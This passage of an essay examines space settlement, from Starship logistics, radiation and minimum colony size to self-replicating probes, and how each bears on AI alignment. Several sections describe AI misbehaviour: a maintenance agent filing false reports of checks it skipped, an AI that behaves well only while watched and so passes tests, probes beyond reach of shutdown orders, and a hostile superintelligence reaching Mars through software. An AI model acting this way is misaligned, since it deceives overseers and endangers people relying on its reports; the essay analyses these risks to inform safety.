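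Shared values would matter more for emulations than for implant users, because emulations could outnumber and outthink everyone else. A perfect copy would start with a human's values, but the memo expresses doubt that even a perfect copy would stay trustworthy in such strange circumstances. The choice of whom to copy would also matter greatly, because any flaw in that person would recur in every copy. The economist Robin Hanson predicts in *The Age of Em* (2016) that most emulations would be copies of fewer than a thousand people, because employers would pick the most productive, so one person's flaw could appear in millions of copies. Developers could rerun tests on a copy, as they can on an AI, but the copy might suffer.

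Current law is not ready for brain emulation. Scanning a living volunteer would count as killing them, so the first subjects would probably be people who had just died. A court would have to decide whether the copy owned the dead person's property and whether switching it off was murder. Idaho and Utah have already barred AI from legal personhood, and a judge might apply those laws to an emulation. A copy without rights could be owned and put to work without pay. But if every copy could vote, a candidate could win an election by making enough copies of himself beforehand.

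## A self-sufficient settlement on the Moon or Mars

Elon Musk, who later founded Neuralink to help people keep up with AI, started his rocket company, SpaceX, in 2002 to settle Mars, partly so that humanity would survive a disaster on Earth. A settlement can serve that purpose only if it is self-sufficient. Minval quotes Musk as hoping that a Mars settlement could survive without supplies from Earth in about 30 years.

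### The Moon first

Early in 2025 Musk called the Moon "a distraction". A year later he changed his mind, and SpaceX now gives priority to a "self-growing city" there. CNN's *Musk clips his Mars settlement ambition, aims for the moon instead* gives his reasons. A ship can leave for the Moon every ten days and arrive in two days, while ships can leave for Mars only every 26 months, when the planets line up, and the trip takes six months. He thinks a city on the Moon would take less than ten years and one on Mars more than 20 years.

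In July 2026 Elon Musk hoped to take tens of thousands of people to a lunar base within ten years. He admitted the number was outrageous, since only a dozen or so people have ever been to the Moon, according to Folk (2026), in *Elon Musk afirma que SpaceX enviará 'miles' de personas a la Luna*. RTTNews' *SpaceX Targets Moon And Mars Colonies With AI Robots* (2026) reports that he expected self-sustaining cities on Mars between 2045 and 2055, and wanted to start shipping construction materials to the Moon and Mars before the end of 2026. SpaceX will almost certainly miss the 2026 date, because its next flight, which iXBT reports could come on 16 December at the earliest, will probably repeat the previous test in Earth orbit.

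All these plans depend on Starship, a two-stage rocket 124 metres tall. It first reached orbit in September 2026. In November its upper stage circled the Earth 14 times and returned to the launch tower, where mechanical arms caught it. IBTimes UK's *SpaceX Starship Catch Brings First Upper-Stage Recovery* reports that the booster on that flight shut down its engines early after a low-fuel alarm and was lost in the Gulf of Mexico. SpaceX had caught three boosters on earlier flights, but it has never recovered both stages from the same flight. It needs to do that routinely to make launches cheap.

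Musk wants robots to arrive before people. Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, would build habitats, install power systems, extract water, and make oxygen and rocket fuel. Tesla built its first production-quality units in autumn 2026 and plans to deliver them to other companies from late 2027. The hands are still the hardest part to design, according to Teslarati's *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots teach themselves*, and Tesla has far less training data for robots than for cars.

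### Ten thousand landings

Starship burns nearly all its propellant to reach orbit, so it has to refuel there before going further. SpaceX plans to launch a storage tank, then a series of tankers to fill it. The ship bound for the Moon would then dock with the tank and refuel. Spacecraft have transferred ordinary propellants to each other since 1978, but never hundreds of tonnes of supercold methane and oxygen. As of August, SpaceX had only moved oxygen between the tanks of a single ship, according to Space Daily's *The biggest unproven technology standing between Starship and Mars* (2026). The November flight didn't test refuelling either.

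Nobody knows how many tankers one landing will take. Teslarati's *The Starship moon landing number NASA and Elon Musk can’t agree on* reports that a member of NASA's safety panel estimated around 22 flights, while Musk expects 6 to 8. The number depends on how much each tanker can lift and how much propellant boils away while it waits. *Do we know how many Starship launches SpaceX will need* (Dinner, 2026) adds that the first crewed landing would need refuelling in two separate orbits.

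SpaceX's *The Moon* advertises cargo delivery from 2028 at $100 million per tonne, with up to 100 tonnes per landing. The company set the same price for Mars, starting in 2030, according to Tesla North's *SpaceX Starship to Begin Moon Cargo Missions in 2028* (2025). Musk has often estimated that a self-sufficient city on Mars would need about a million tonnes of cargo. At the advertised price, that would cost $100 trillion, close to the world's annual economic output.

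The price will presumably fall, and settlement plans rely on it falling steeply. *Plan for Building a 1000 Person Martian Colony* (Donofrio, 2021) assumed $500 per kilogram, one two-hundredth of the present price. Musk's million tonnes would then cost $500 billion to deliver, but would still take 10,000 landings, or 70,000 launches if each landing needed six tankers. Spreading the landings over ten launch windows, or about 22 years, would mean sending a thousand ships to Mars in each window. SpaceX's Falcon 9, the world's most frequently flown rocket, made 165 launches in 2025.

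AI below superintelligence would ease this problem. It can help engineers design and operate rockets, though it can't reduce the energy needed to leave Earth. Robots could help more by making steel, glass and propellant on the Moon or Mars, so rockets would have less to carry from Earth.

### Radiation

Earth's magnetic field and atmosphere block most cosmic rays, which are fast atomic nuclei from outside the solar system. A detector on the Curiosity rover measured radiation during the flight to Mars in 2011 and 2012, and again after landing. *Radiation environment in exploration-class space missions and plants’ responses* collects these readings along with others from the Moon and the International Space Station. Sieverts measure radiation by the biological harm it does, and a millisievert is a thousandth of a sievert. The yearly figures below are the daily ones multiplied by 365.

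| Place | Dose per day (millisieverts) | Dose per year (sieverts) |
|---|---|---|
| Space station | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Spacecraft on the way to Mars | 1.84 | 0.67 |
| Surface of the Moon | 1.37 | 0.50 |
| Surface of Mars | 0.64 | 0.23 |

Zeitlin, Hassler and colleagues used data from the same detector to estimate that even the shortest round trip would give an astronaut 0.66 sieverts (*Measurements of Energetic Particle Radiation in Transit to Mars*, 2013). A 500-day stay on the surface adds 0.32, for a total of about one sievert. That raises the chance of dying of cancer by roughly five percentage points, according to Physics Today's *Curiosity measures radiation dose for Martian travel* (2013). NASA's standard at the time allowed a 3% risk of death from radiation and required 95% confidence that the true risk was no higher (Cucinotta, Kim and colleagues, *How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, 2013).

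Settlers would make the trip only once, but they would stay much longer. Thirty years on the surface of Mars without protection would add 7 sieverts. A few metres of soil over the roof would stop most of that radiation, and robots could do the digging before anyone arrived. AI could therefore largely remove the radiation danger on the surface, though settlers would have to live mostly underground. They would still receive about a third of a sievert on the journey out, unless ships became faster or better shielded.

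### Gravity, pregnancy and childhood

Gravity is 38% of Earth's on Mars and 17% on the Moon. Only the twelve Apollo astronauts who walked on the Moon have lived in partial gravity, none of them for much more than three days. Nearly everything else doctors know about low gravity's effects on people comes from astronauts in weightlessness, which weakens muscles and bones. Partial gravity may prevent some of this weakening. *Lunar gravity prevents skeletal muscle atrophy but not myofiber type shift in mice* (2023) found that mice kept at one sixth of Earth's gravity in a centrifuge on the space station maintained their muscle mass, although their muscle fibres still changed type.

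Those mice were adults, but a lasting settlement also needs children. Holden (2025), in *Spaceborne and spaceborn*, treats pregnancy as a series of steps from fertilisation to the newborn's development, each with its own chance of success. On Earth, about 30% of fertilised eggs lead to a live birth, and most of the rest are lost before the mother knows she is pregnant. If ten steps each became 5% less likely to succeed, only about 18% would lead to a live birth. Holden thinks a healthy birth on an interplanetary voyage is possible but less likely than on Earth, and warns that brain damage might not show until years later.

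No mammal has gone from conception to birth in space. *Effects of gravity, microgravity or microgravity simulation on early mouse embryogenesis* reviews the first two experiments with mouse embryos in space, from 2020 and 2023, which covered only the first few days of development. *Technologized Reproduction in Space* lists other unknowns, including how well sperm find the egg without gravity. American rules limit the radiation dose to a fetus to 5 millisieverts over the whole pregnancy if the mother works with radiation. On the surface of Mars, the fetus of an unshielded woman would exceed that limit in eight days.

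AI does little to remove this obstacle. Somebody has to raise several generations of animals at 38% of Earth's gravity, and then the first children would take 20 years to grow up. The animal work could start in a large centrifuge in orbit, long before anyone settled Mars. If the results were bad, people would have to spend much of their lives in rotating buildings, or settle in rotating stations instead of on a planet.

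### Air, food and power

In 1991 eight people sealed themselves into Biosphere 2, a glass complex in Arizona covering more than a hectare, to see whether they could live for two years on what grew inside. Oxygen fell from 21% of the air to about 14% in 16 months, and the managers had to pump more in. Microbes in the rich soil were using up the oxygen, and the concrete was absorbing the carbon dioxide they gave off, so plants couldn't turn it back into oxygen. A Chinese team later had more success with a laboratory called Lunar Palace 1, where volunteers took turns living for 370 days. The team reported recycling 98% of the materials the volunteers needed.

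An AI monitoring hundreds of readings might have noticed the trouble in Arizona sooner. But engineers mostly learn how a closed ecosystem fails by running one for years, so AI would only partly solve this problem.

Growing food also takes a lot of power. A person eats about 2,500 kilocalories a day, an average of 120 watts. If crops turn 2% of the electricity used by their lamps into food, feeding one person takes 6 kilowatts. A million people would need 6 gigawatts, the output of about six large nuclear reactors, not counting power for heating or smelting iron. Sunlight is free, but Mars gets less than half as much as Earth, and dust storms can dim it for weeks. Most of the Moon has nights two weeks long, which is one reason NASA wants its base near the south pole, where some high ground is nearly always lit. Robots could install the reactors or solar panels, but someone would still have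 to ship or manufacture that equipment.

### Is 110 people enough?

People have lived in Antarctic research stations for decades, but the stations still depend on ships and aircraft for food, fuel and spare parts. An outpost on Mars would also depend on deliveries, at a much higher price. Packaged food for an astronaut weighs about 1.8 kilograms a day, so at SpaceX's advertised rate, shipping a year's food for one person would cost around $66 million. Adding people would raise the cost without making the outpost independent. *An Exploration of Mars Colonization with Agent-Based Modeling* (2023) found that a colony could keep its population stable starting from as few as 22 people, but the simulated colonists had plenty of supplies.

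A self-sufficient settlement has to make everything it can't live without, including the tools that make the other tools. Salotti (2020), in *Minimum Number of Settlers for Survival on Another Planet*, estimated that this would take at least 110 people on Mars. He compared the hours of work that survival requires with the hours people have. Working together saves time because many people can share one water system or one furnace:

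hours each person must work = sum over tasks of (hours for someone living alone ÷ *n*^*a*)

Here *n* is the number of settlers and *a* measures how well they can share a task. Someone living alone would spend 5,640 hours of each Martian year (687 days) producing metal. Salotti sets *a* at 0.6 for this task, so each of 100 settlers would spend about 356 hours on it. Farming time per person falls less as the group grows, because twice as many people need twice as much food. Salotti added up the time needed for more than 30 tasks and looked for the smallest group that could do them all. At 110 people, about half of the work is social, such as raising children and caring for the sick.

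The published figures don't quite produce 110. Salotti allows 10 hours in 24 for sleep, meals and washing, and removes a quarter of the population as too young or old to work. This should leave 14/24 × 0.75, or 44% of everyone's time, for work. He multiplies the 10 hours by 0.75 instead and gets 31%. With his list of tasks, 31% would require about 250 people and 44% about 93. The answer is also sensitive to his guesses about sharing. Lowering *a* for industrial work from 0.6 to 0.45, which is within his margin of error, would raise the requirement from 93 people to about 190.

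Salotti's assumptions and omissions matter more than his arithmetic. He assumes that the settlers start with a working base and can find the minerals they need. He also assumes they can make solar cells and spacesuits without computers or robots, which he admits would be difficult. He leaves accidents, epidemics and feuds to later studies, though they could easily ruin a group this small. The survivors would live simply and recover a modern society only "after centuries of development". He calls 110 a rough estimate, and it is best read as the size of a village that might survive.

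Other estimates are larger because they are for more demanding goals. *Mars Colonization* cites the astronomer Chris Impey's figure of at least 5,000 people for long-term survival. Musk talks about a million. In a 2010 essay, *Insufficient Data*, the novelist Charles Stross guessed that it takes at least a hundred million people to keep our present technology going.

Computer chips are one example of why the number gets so large. The machines that print the most advanced chips have about 100,000 parts and come from a single Dutch company with thousands of suppliers. Those suppliers need pure chemicals, precision mirrors and people who have spent their careers on one step of the process. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Elon Musk wants to build AI satellite factories on the moon* that SpaceX's planned lunar factories would use local materials but get their chips from Earth.

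Robots could do much of the labour, so AI eases this obstacle more than any other. But robots need chips, and a settlement that relied on them would stop working when its last chip failed. Settlers could stockpile chips, since one Starship could carry ten million at 10 grams each. That supply might last for decades, long enough to build a simple chip factory if they had planned for it. Stockpiling motors, seals, medicines and everything else that wears out or gets used up would take far more ships.

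### The case against going soon

Kelly Weinersmith, a biologist, and Zach Weinersmith, a cartoonist, began their research as enthusiasts for space settlement, but in *A City on Mars* (2023) they conclude that people shouldn't attempt it soon. They argue that so much is unknown about closed ecosystems and pregnancy beyond Earth that starting families there would amount to an experiment on children. They also argue that even after a nuclear war or severe climate change, Earth would be much easier to live on than Mars because it would still have air, water and soil. They fear that countries would fight over the few good sites, such as the lunar craters that hold ice. They would rather spend decades on research and then send a large group, which they call "wait-and-go-big".

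Robert Zubrin, the engineer who founded the Mars Society, makes the opposite case in *The New World on Mars* (2024). He expects a labour shortage to push settlers to invent robots, crops and reactors, which they could license to Earth to pay for imports. He has long considered the radiation an acceptable risk, and often says that smokers sent to Mars without tobacco would lower their chance of cancer. Other supporters add that people learn how to live in a place mainly by going there, so they would learn little by waiting.

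Zubrin argues that people already accept greater dangers on high mountains. This is a good argument for adults, but it doesn't extend to children, who would not have chosen the risk and might grow up with bones too weak for a visit to Earth. Much of the dispute is about timing, since a sensible settler would also start with the research the Weinersmiths want, such as breeding animals at 38% of Earth's gravity and running sealed habitats for years. A base staffed by adult volunteers would suit both sides, but a deadline for a million residents would suit only the advocates of settlement.

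### Who owns Mars, who pays, and who controls the air

The Outer Space Treaty bars countries from claiming the Moon or a planet as territory, whether by declaring sovereignty, using the land or occupying it. Countries must also authorise and continually supervise what their companies do in space, so an American settlement would stay under American supervision. The treaty gives a company no way to free a settlement on Mars from government control, although the terms of service for SpaceX's Starlink internet system describe Mars as a "free planet" over which no government on Earth has authority.

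Since 2015, American law has let citizens own what they mine in space, but nobody can buy the ground itself. City AM's *SpaceX IPO prospectus is notably vague on Musk's long-term ambitions* suggests that if SpaceX did acquire land on the Moon or Mars, it could become the greatest property story in history. Investors would have to hope that governments change or ignore the Outer Space Treaty. Any country can withdraw with a year's notice, but others might then claim sites of their own.

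NASA has chosen eight companies, including SpaceX, to compete for up to $10 billion of deliveries to a lunar base, which is enough money for a small outpost. The agency plans to set up power and communications there between 2029 and 2032, and to make the base suitable for long stays after that. Fortune (2026) reports that SpaceX's board has also promised Musk a billion shares, but only if the company reaches a market value of $7.5 trillion and Mars has a permanent colony of a million people. The award gives Musk a reason to build the colony, but no customer has yet offered to buy anything from a colony there.

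Whoever funds a settlement may also control its air. In a company town on Earth, an unhappy worker can lose both job and home but can usually move to the next town. On Mars, the next ship home might be two years away, and the employer would run the oxygen supply. The astrobiologist Charles Cockell has warned for years that this makes tyranny easy. The Outer Space Treaty offers some protection, because a spacecraft and its crew stay under the jurisdiction of the country that registered it, but a court on Earth couldn't send anyone to inspect the oxygen equipment. Settlers would be better protected if the settlement had several independent oxygen plants, controlled by different people, before many families moved in.

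### Would a settlement insure humanity against AI?

Whether a refuge helps depends on the disaster. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chance that various disasters would destroy humanity's future within a century. He put asteroids at one in a million, large volcanic eruptions at one in 10,000, nuclear war at one in 1,000, engineered pandemics at one in 30, and AI that doesn't share our values at one in ten. These estimates are judgements rather than measurements, but they show where protection would be most valuable.

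A self-sufficient settlement would protect well against the first four. A plague is the best example, because a ship takes six months to reach Mars and an infected crew would probably fall ill on the way. The Moon is a worse refuge from plague, since passengers could arrive before they had symptoms. A settlement in either place would need to be self-sufficient by the time disaster struck, because an outpost that relied on Earth would survive only until its spare parts ran out.

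Cheaper refuges on Earth might protect humanity nearly as well. Nick Beckstead argued in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?* (2015) that purpose-built shelters would prevent extinction in only a narrow range of disasters, partly because submarines, remote islands and isolated communities already provide some protection. A sealed town in Antarctica would be far easier to build than one on Mars, though also easier for an enemy to reach. The political scientist Daniel Deudney argues in *Dark Skies* (2020) that settling space would make extinction more likely, because rival worlds would have new reasons for war and could learn to steer asteroids at each other.

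A hostile superintelligence differs from other threats because it could follow the settlers. According to a 2017 *Vanity Fair* profile, Musk told Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of DeepMind, that Mars would be a refuge if AI turned on humanity, and Hassabis replied that the AI would follow people there. It might not need a rocket, because a radio signal reaches Mars within minutes and the settlement's life support, robots and factories would all run on software. SpaceX wants 100,000 satellites to connect Earth, the Moon and Mars and to supply computing power to the robots, which would give an attacker an easy route into the settlement's systems. The settlers could cut the link, but a superintelligence that controlled Earth's factories would have years to send machines. It would have a reason to send them, since survivors able to build a rival AI would be among the few remaining threats to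 it.

Some AI disasters would stay on Earth. An AI too weak to take over the world might still help someone release a plague or start a nuclear war, and a Mars settlement would protect against these as well as it would against plagues and wars that didn't involve AI. The settlement might also survive a rogue AI if the AI destroyed the industry it needed to keep running before it could reach other planets. But distance would at best delay the outcome that most worries people like Yudkowsky.

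A settlement might also be ready too late. Musk himself forecasts that Martian cities will become self-sustaining between 2045 and 2055, so they couldn't serve as a refuge from a superintelligence built before then. People would have to solve alignment or enforce a ban first, so a settlement can't substitute for either.

### Which of its machines must be trustworthy

The systems that keep people breathing can be simple. A controller that opens a valve when oxygen falls doesn't need to plan or understand anything, so engineers can test it and back it up with alarms and hand-operated valves. Like AlphaFold, such a controller raises few alignment concerns.

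Robots that improvise repairs need more trust, because they would be agents and the radio delay would keep anyone on Earth from stopping one in the middle of a mistake. The lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's tests was 0.8%. At that rate, a maintenance agent with one chance a day to report a check it hadn't done would file about three false reports a year. A missed inspection that might close a factory on Earth for a week could kill everyone in a sealed habitat. Engineers could catch many false reports with separate sensors that the agent couldn't alter, and they could keep every building pressurised for months before anyone moved in.

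These checks work while people understand most of what the machines do. A settlement of 10,000 people that kept up modern industry would need machines to do the work of the millions of specialists it lacked. Those machines would design parts, run chemical plants, and diagnose faults that no resident had studied. People could check only a small part of this work, so the AI would need to be reliably aligned. It would also be the kind of AI that Aguirre wants to forbid. To rely on weaker AI, the settlers would have to bring many more people or accept something closer to Salotti's village.

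Settling space also does nothing to stop others from building superintelligence, and SpaceX's plans would advance AI development. The company bought Musk's AI firm, xAI, in February 2026 and hopes to earn money from satellites that do AI computing in orbit. A treaty like MIRI's, which relies on inspecting registered chips, would have to cover those satellites. It could easily cover an outpost that imported its chips, because inspectors could count them before launch, but a settlement that could make its own would be much harder to police. Each step towards self-sufficiency brings a settlement closer to making its own chips.

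## Self-replicating probes and settlement of other stars

A settlement that could make everything it needed, including its own chips, could also build another settlement. A self-replicating probe would do this with no people on board. It would land on an asteroid, make copies of itself from local materials and send them on to other stars. Many writers call these machines von Neumann probes, after John von Neumann, who worked out in the 1940s how a machine could copy itself.

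*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) calculates what it would take to send self-replicating probes to every galaxy they could ever reach. The aim was to sharpen the old puzzle of why we see no sign of aliens, not to recommend the project. If humans could start settling the universe fairly soon, aliens in millions of other galaxies would already have had time to reach us.

### Taking Mercury apart

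The launches need a lot of energy, so the plan starts by building a Dyson swarm, a set of mirrors and solar collectors surrounding the sun. Mercury would supply the material because it is close to the sun and mostly metal. Machines would begin with one square kilometre of solar panels on its surface and use the power to mine rock and metal and throw them into space. Factories in space would turn half of this material into collectors, which would beam power back to the mines.

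Armstrong and Sandberg's assumptions are enough to work out the first round:

- Sunlight at Mercury's distance delivers about 9,000 watts per square metre, so the first square kilometre receives 9 gigawatts.
- A third of this becomes usable power, and a tenth of that, 0.3 gigawatts, goes into lifting material.
- Lifting a kilogram off Mercury takes about 9 million joules, so the machines lift 33 kilograms a second, or 5.3 million tonnes in five years.
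- Half of that, at 3.9 kilograms per square metre, makes about 670 square kilometres of collectors.

A full swarm needs about 4 × 10^16 square kilometres of collectors. If every five-year round multiplied the area by 670, the swarm would double about every six months and be complete after six rounds, or 30 years. This simple calculation assumes that each round's material becomes collectors all at once. In Armstrong and Sandberg's model, construction takes 31 years, with most of the planet dismantled in the last four.

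Exponential growth makes the plan tolerant of inefficiency. If the mines lifted only a tenth as much, each round would still multiply the area by 67, and the job would take about 45 years. But if there were one essential part the factories couldn't make, growth would depend on deliveries from Earth.

### Six hours of sunlight

Fixed launchers, such as long magnetic guns, would fire the probes, so each probe would need fuel only for slowing down. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that the self-copying part weighs 30 grams. With a fusion rocket to slow it down from 80% of the speed of light, the whole probe weighs 15 tonnes and needs 9 × 10^20 joules to launch. Sending two probes to each of 762 million galaxies needs 1.4 × 10^30 joules, or twice that if the launcher wastes half the energy. The swarm supplies 1.3 × 10^26 watts, so the launches use about six hours of its output, including the waste.

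| Rocket for slowing down | Launch speed (share of light speed) | Galaxies within reach | Launch time, 30-gram replicator | Launch time, 500-tonne replicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 80% | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

Reaching only the nearest star would not require dismantling Mercury. By the same formulas, a 500-tonne replicator travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would weigh about 1,600 tonnes with its fusion fuel. Launching it would take slightly more energy than the world now uses in two years, and the trip would last 42 years. Beckstead (2014) lists high costs and delayed returns among the obstacles to interstellar settlement, and expects advances in AI and robotics to ease many of them.

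### Where the plan is weakest

Armstrong and Sandberg consider their figures for dust and rocket efficiency the most vulnerable. At 99% of the speed of light, a grain weighing about a billionth of a gram hits with roughly the energy of a grenade. They therefore assume 40 probes are sent to each galaxy so that one should arrive. If space held ten times as many dangerous grains, the most distant galaxies would each need hundreds of trillions of probes. Halving the efficiency of the fission rocket would raise the launch weight of a fission-powered probe from about 31 tonnes to nearly 10,000.

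The 30-gram replicator is an even bigger assumption. Armstrong and Sandberg point out that an acorn weighs about a gram and grows into a tree, but an acorn starts with soil, air and water. The 500-tonne figure comes from a cautious 1980 design by Robert Freitas, whose probe would take 500 years to copy itself. Nobody has built a machine of any size that makes all its own parts from rock.

Running the plan doesn't obviously require superintelligence. Freitas's probe needed only basic AI, and bacteria copy themselves with no intelligence. Most of the work on Mercury would be mining, smelting and assembly, repeated an enormous number of times, so the machines would need to be reliable and able to repair one another. People could live nearby to deal with unusual problems.

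Armstrong and Sandberg go further and assume that people can automate any task that anyone can perform. Taken literally, this includes AI research, so people would also have the means to build superintelligence. Inventing the machines may also be much harder than running them. Armstrong and Sandberg allow a few millennia for the technology, but people who want it within their own lifetimes would probably need AI that Aguirre and the Sanders bill would forbid.

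### When a correction arrives too late

According to The Space Review's *Not so dark skies*, Mars is between 54.6 million and 401 million kilometres from Earth, so a radio signal takes 3 to 22 minutes to reach it. A signal to the nearest star takes 4.2 years.

A supervisor on Earth who sees a factory on Mars making the wrong parts can shut it down within an hour. At the nearest star, it would take 8.4 years for news of the fault to reach Earth and the order to stop to travel back. If the machines there multiplied as fast as the collectors around Mercury, one faulty factory would have become more than 50,000 by then, and the order would work only if the machines still obeyed it.

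The astronomer Milan Ćirković is less worried about the nearest stars. In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, he compares delays of years or decades to those that ancient empires coped with, and thinks longer lives would make them easier to bear. He considers only delays of millennia or more a serious difficulty. The comparison understates the problem, because a letter from Rome could reach a distant province within months, and a disloyal governor couldn't copy himself as a self-replicating probe could.

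### Perfect copies of a mistaken goal

Carl Sagan and William Newman argued in 1983 that no sensible civilisation would build self-replicating probes, because a copying error might produce a probe that ignored its limits and turned the whole galaxy into more probes. Keith Wiley replies in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) that computers already copy data with almost no uncorrected errors. Each new probe could calculate a checksum, a short number that depends on every bit of its program, and shut down if the number was wrong. Exploring the galaxy would take about 100 billion copies, and a random error has about a 1 in 10^77 chance of passing a 256-bit checksum, so the checksum would almost certainly never miss one.

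Hardware is harder to protect than software. Axel Kowald points out in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?* (2016) that machines cut, weld and weigh with limited accuracy, so each generation could be slightly worse than the last even if its software is copied perfectly. Probes could check their tools against something that doesn't wear out, such as the wavelength of light from a particular atom. If this failed, the result would usually be a broken probe, which is wasteful but not very dangerous.

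In *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales* (2013), Arwen Nicholson and Duncan Forgan consider a more alarming mutation that makes some probes prey on others. They note that a predator with the same top speed as its prey would rarely catch probes that were always moving outwards. Armstrong and Sandberg's plan also gives probes fewer chances to mutate, because it sends them directly to every galaxy instead of hopping between neighbours. Reaching the last star would take only two or three generations of probes, although the machines would copy themselves many more times while building up industry at each stop.

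Accurate copying does not help if the first probe has the wrong goal. Suppose its designers want it to leave living planets alone, and train it to recognise life using examples from Earth. It might then fail to recognise life that looks different, and a checksum would ensure that every copy had the same flaw.

Years of testing near Earth would catch some mistakes. But an AI that behaves well only while people are watching would pass the tests, and nobody would be watching a probe at another star. A probe that learns might also change its behaviour even if its original program stayed intact. Designers could prevent it from learning, but it would then cope badly with anything they hadn't foreseen.

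Strict limits on a probe's copying would be easier to guarantee than its good judgement. A counter could stop production after a fixed number of copies, or each round of copying could require a coded permission from Earth. Engineers can state these rules exactly and protect them with checksums. But even at the nearest star, waiting for permission would add more than eight years to each round, so a rival's probes that didn't need it would spread much faster.

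### Deudney's case against expansion

Deudney's warning about rival worlds steering asteroids at each other would apply even if every machine worked as intended. The technology for diverting an asteroid from Earth could also aim one at it, and the rivals would live far apart, have little in common and share no government. He also argues in *Dark Skies* that using space as a route for long-range missiles has already made nuclear war more likely.

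The Space Review lists the other dangers in the book. Military pressure from space could weaken arms-control treaties and push Earth towards a totalitarian world government. Settlers could evolve into new species with no loyalty to ours, and their experiments could create threats that nobody can foresee. Deudney would postpone settlement for at least several centuries.

The Space Review replies that asteroids make poor weapons. Making one hit Earth takes far more precision than making it miss, changing its course may take decades, and astronomers would probably notice. Nuclear weapons are easier to aim and hide. The review concedes that routine asteroid mining could eventually make such attacks practical. Its best objection is that Deudney never compares his dangers with those of staying on one planet, where a single war or plague could kill everyone. Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2023)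 also says that Deudney gives little reason to think his own policies would turn out better.

In reply to a related argument by the philosopher Phil Torres, Ćirković suggests that descendants who were no longer biological would also lose the instincts that cause wars. This is optimistic, because states often fight out of fear of each other, and an AI with almost any goal has reasons to secure resources before a rival does.

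*Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (Stone, 2025) argues that the risk of catastrophe grows with the number of settled star systems. Suppose people settle 100 million systems, and each has a one-in-a-billion chance per century of releasing something that could destroy them all. The chance that at least one does so is about 10% per century and more than 99% over 5,000 years. Stone's candidates include self-replicating machines programmed to kill, which he considers certainly possible and 75% likely to be able to end a galactic civilisation.

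The calculation assumes that such a weapon exists, that the systems act independently and that the risk never falls. Ćirković doubts the first assumption, because scattering the galaxy's stars would take the energy in more than 3,000 suns' worth of matter. But hostile replicators could kill the inhabitants without moving the stars, drawing power from each star they reached.

It is uncertain whether defenders could stop hostile replicators. Stone expects attackers to have the advantage in the long run, because he thinks destructive power will eventually defeat any defence. The podcast host Rob Wiblin, drawing on an analysis by Millidge, argues that distance strongly favours the defender in a war between galaxies. A laser fired from the Andromeda galaxy would take 2.5 million years to arrive, so it would miss any target that moved unpredictably. Defenders could also push a missile off course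 with much less energy than it took to launch. But they would still need a nearly perfect monitoring system to find the replicators early.

Earth has little of this protection, since anyone can predict its orbit and its nearest rivals would be only light-minutes away. Deudney's warning is therefore most convincing within the solar system, where settlement would begin.

A strong defence would also make early mistakes permanent. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* points out that if star systems are easy to defend, whoever reaches them first could keep them indefinitely. The advantage could begin in our own solar system, because the sun gives off about two billion times as much energy as reaches Earth. *How to make the future better* warns that one country or company could use such resources to dominate the rest without fighting, and suggests delaying large-scale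 settlement. If collectors doubled every six months or so, a two-year head start would give a company about 13 times as much energy as its rivals, even if its machines were perfectly obedient.

### Would human settlers drift too?

Armstrong and Sandberg note that a ship carrying several couples, a database and a factory would also count as a von Neumann probe. If the ship travelled at a tenth of the speed of light, children born on the way would be middle-aged when they reached the nearest star. They would have grown up in a tiny society that received news from Earth years late.

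Settlers' values would almost certainly change, as values on Earth have over the last few centuries. But settlers with ordinary human brains would probably still care about their children, their friends and their own freedom. They would also multiply slowly, doubling perhaps once in a generation, so people on Earth would have decades to notice if they turned hostile and to prepare.

Changes in human values over generations can also correct mistakes. The great-grandchildren of fanatical colonists might be tolerant, while a probe designed to protect its goal would always keep it. This makes people safer founders than machines if nobody is sure which values to send. The advantage shrinks if the settlers redesign their own brains, and emulated crews could copy themselves as quickly as machines could.

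### How far people can go without solving alignment

Exploration can go ahead even if alignment is unsolved. A probe that only photographs a planet and sends back the pictures can safely go to any star, because it can't copy itself.

Within the solar system, people could probably control self-copying factories by withholding an essential part, such as chips. If a factory misbehaved, people would stop supplying it with chips, and it could make no more working copies. This would work on Mars or Mercury if growth was slow enough for people to inspect the factories they were supplying. The full Mercury plan would be too fast for that, since the factories would take apart most of the planet in four years.

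A probe at another star would have to make everything itself, because chips sent from Earth would take decades to arrive. A simple probe with a fixed limit on copies might still be acceptable without alignment, but one that had to use its own judgement and multiply freely would need to be aligned before it left.

Human crews with limited tools could reach other stars without aligned AI, but nobody could stop them from building a superintelligence once they arrived, because inspectors from Earth would take decades to get there. A strategy of avoiding superintelligence would therefore have to succeed separately at every settled star, for as long as anyone lived there. Stone thinks that only a superintelligence spreading with the settlers, or ahead of them, could enforce such rules, which would require that superintelligence to be aligned. He would ban interstellar travel until people have worked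 out how to govern it.

He admits that the first launch might not be irreversible, because later ships could overtake it. A ship travelling at half the speed of light could leave 33 years after one travelling at a tenth of light speed and reach the nearest star at the same time.
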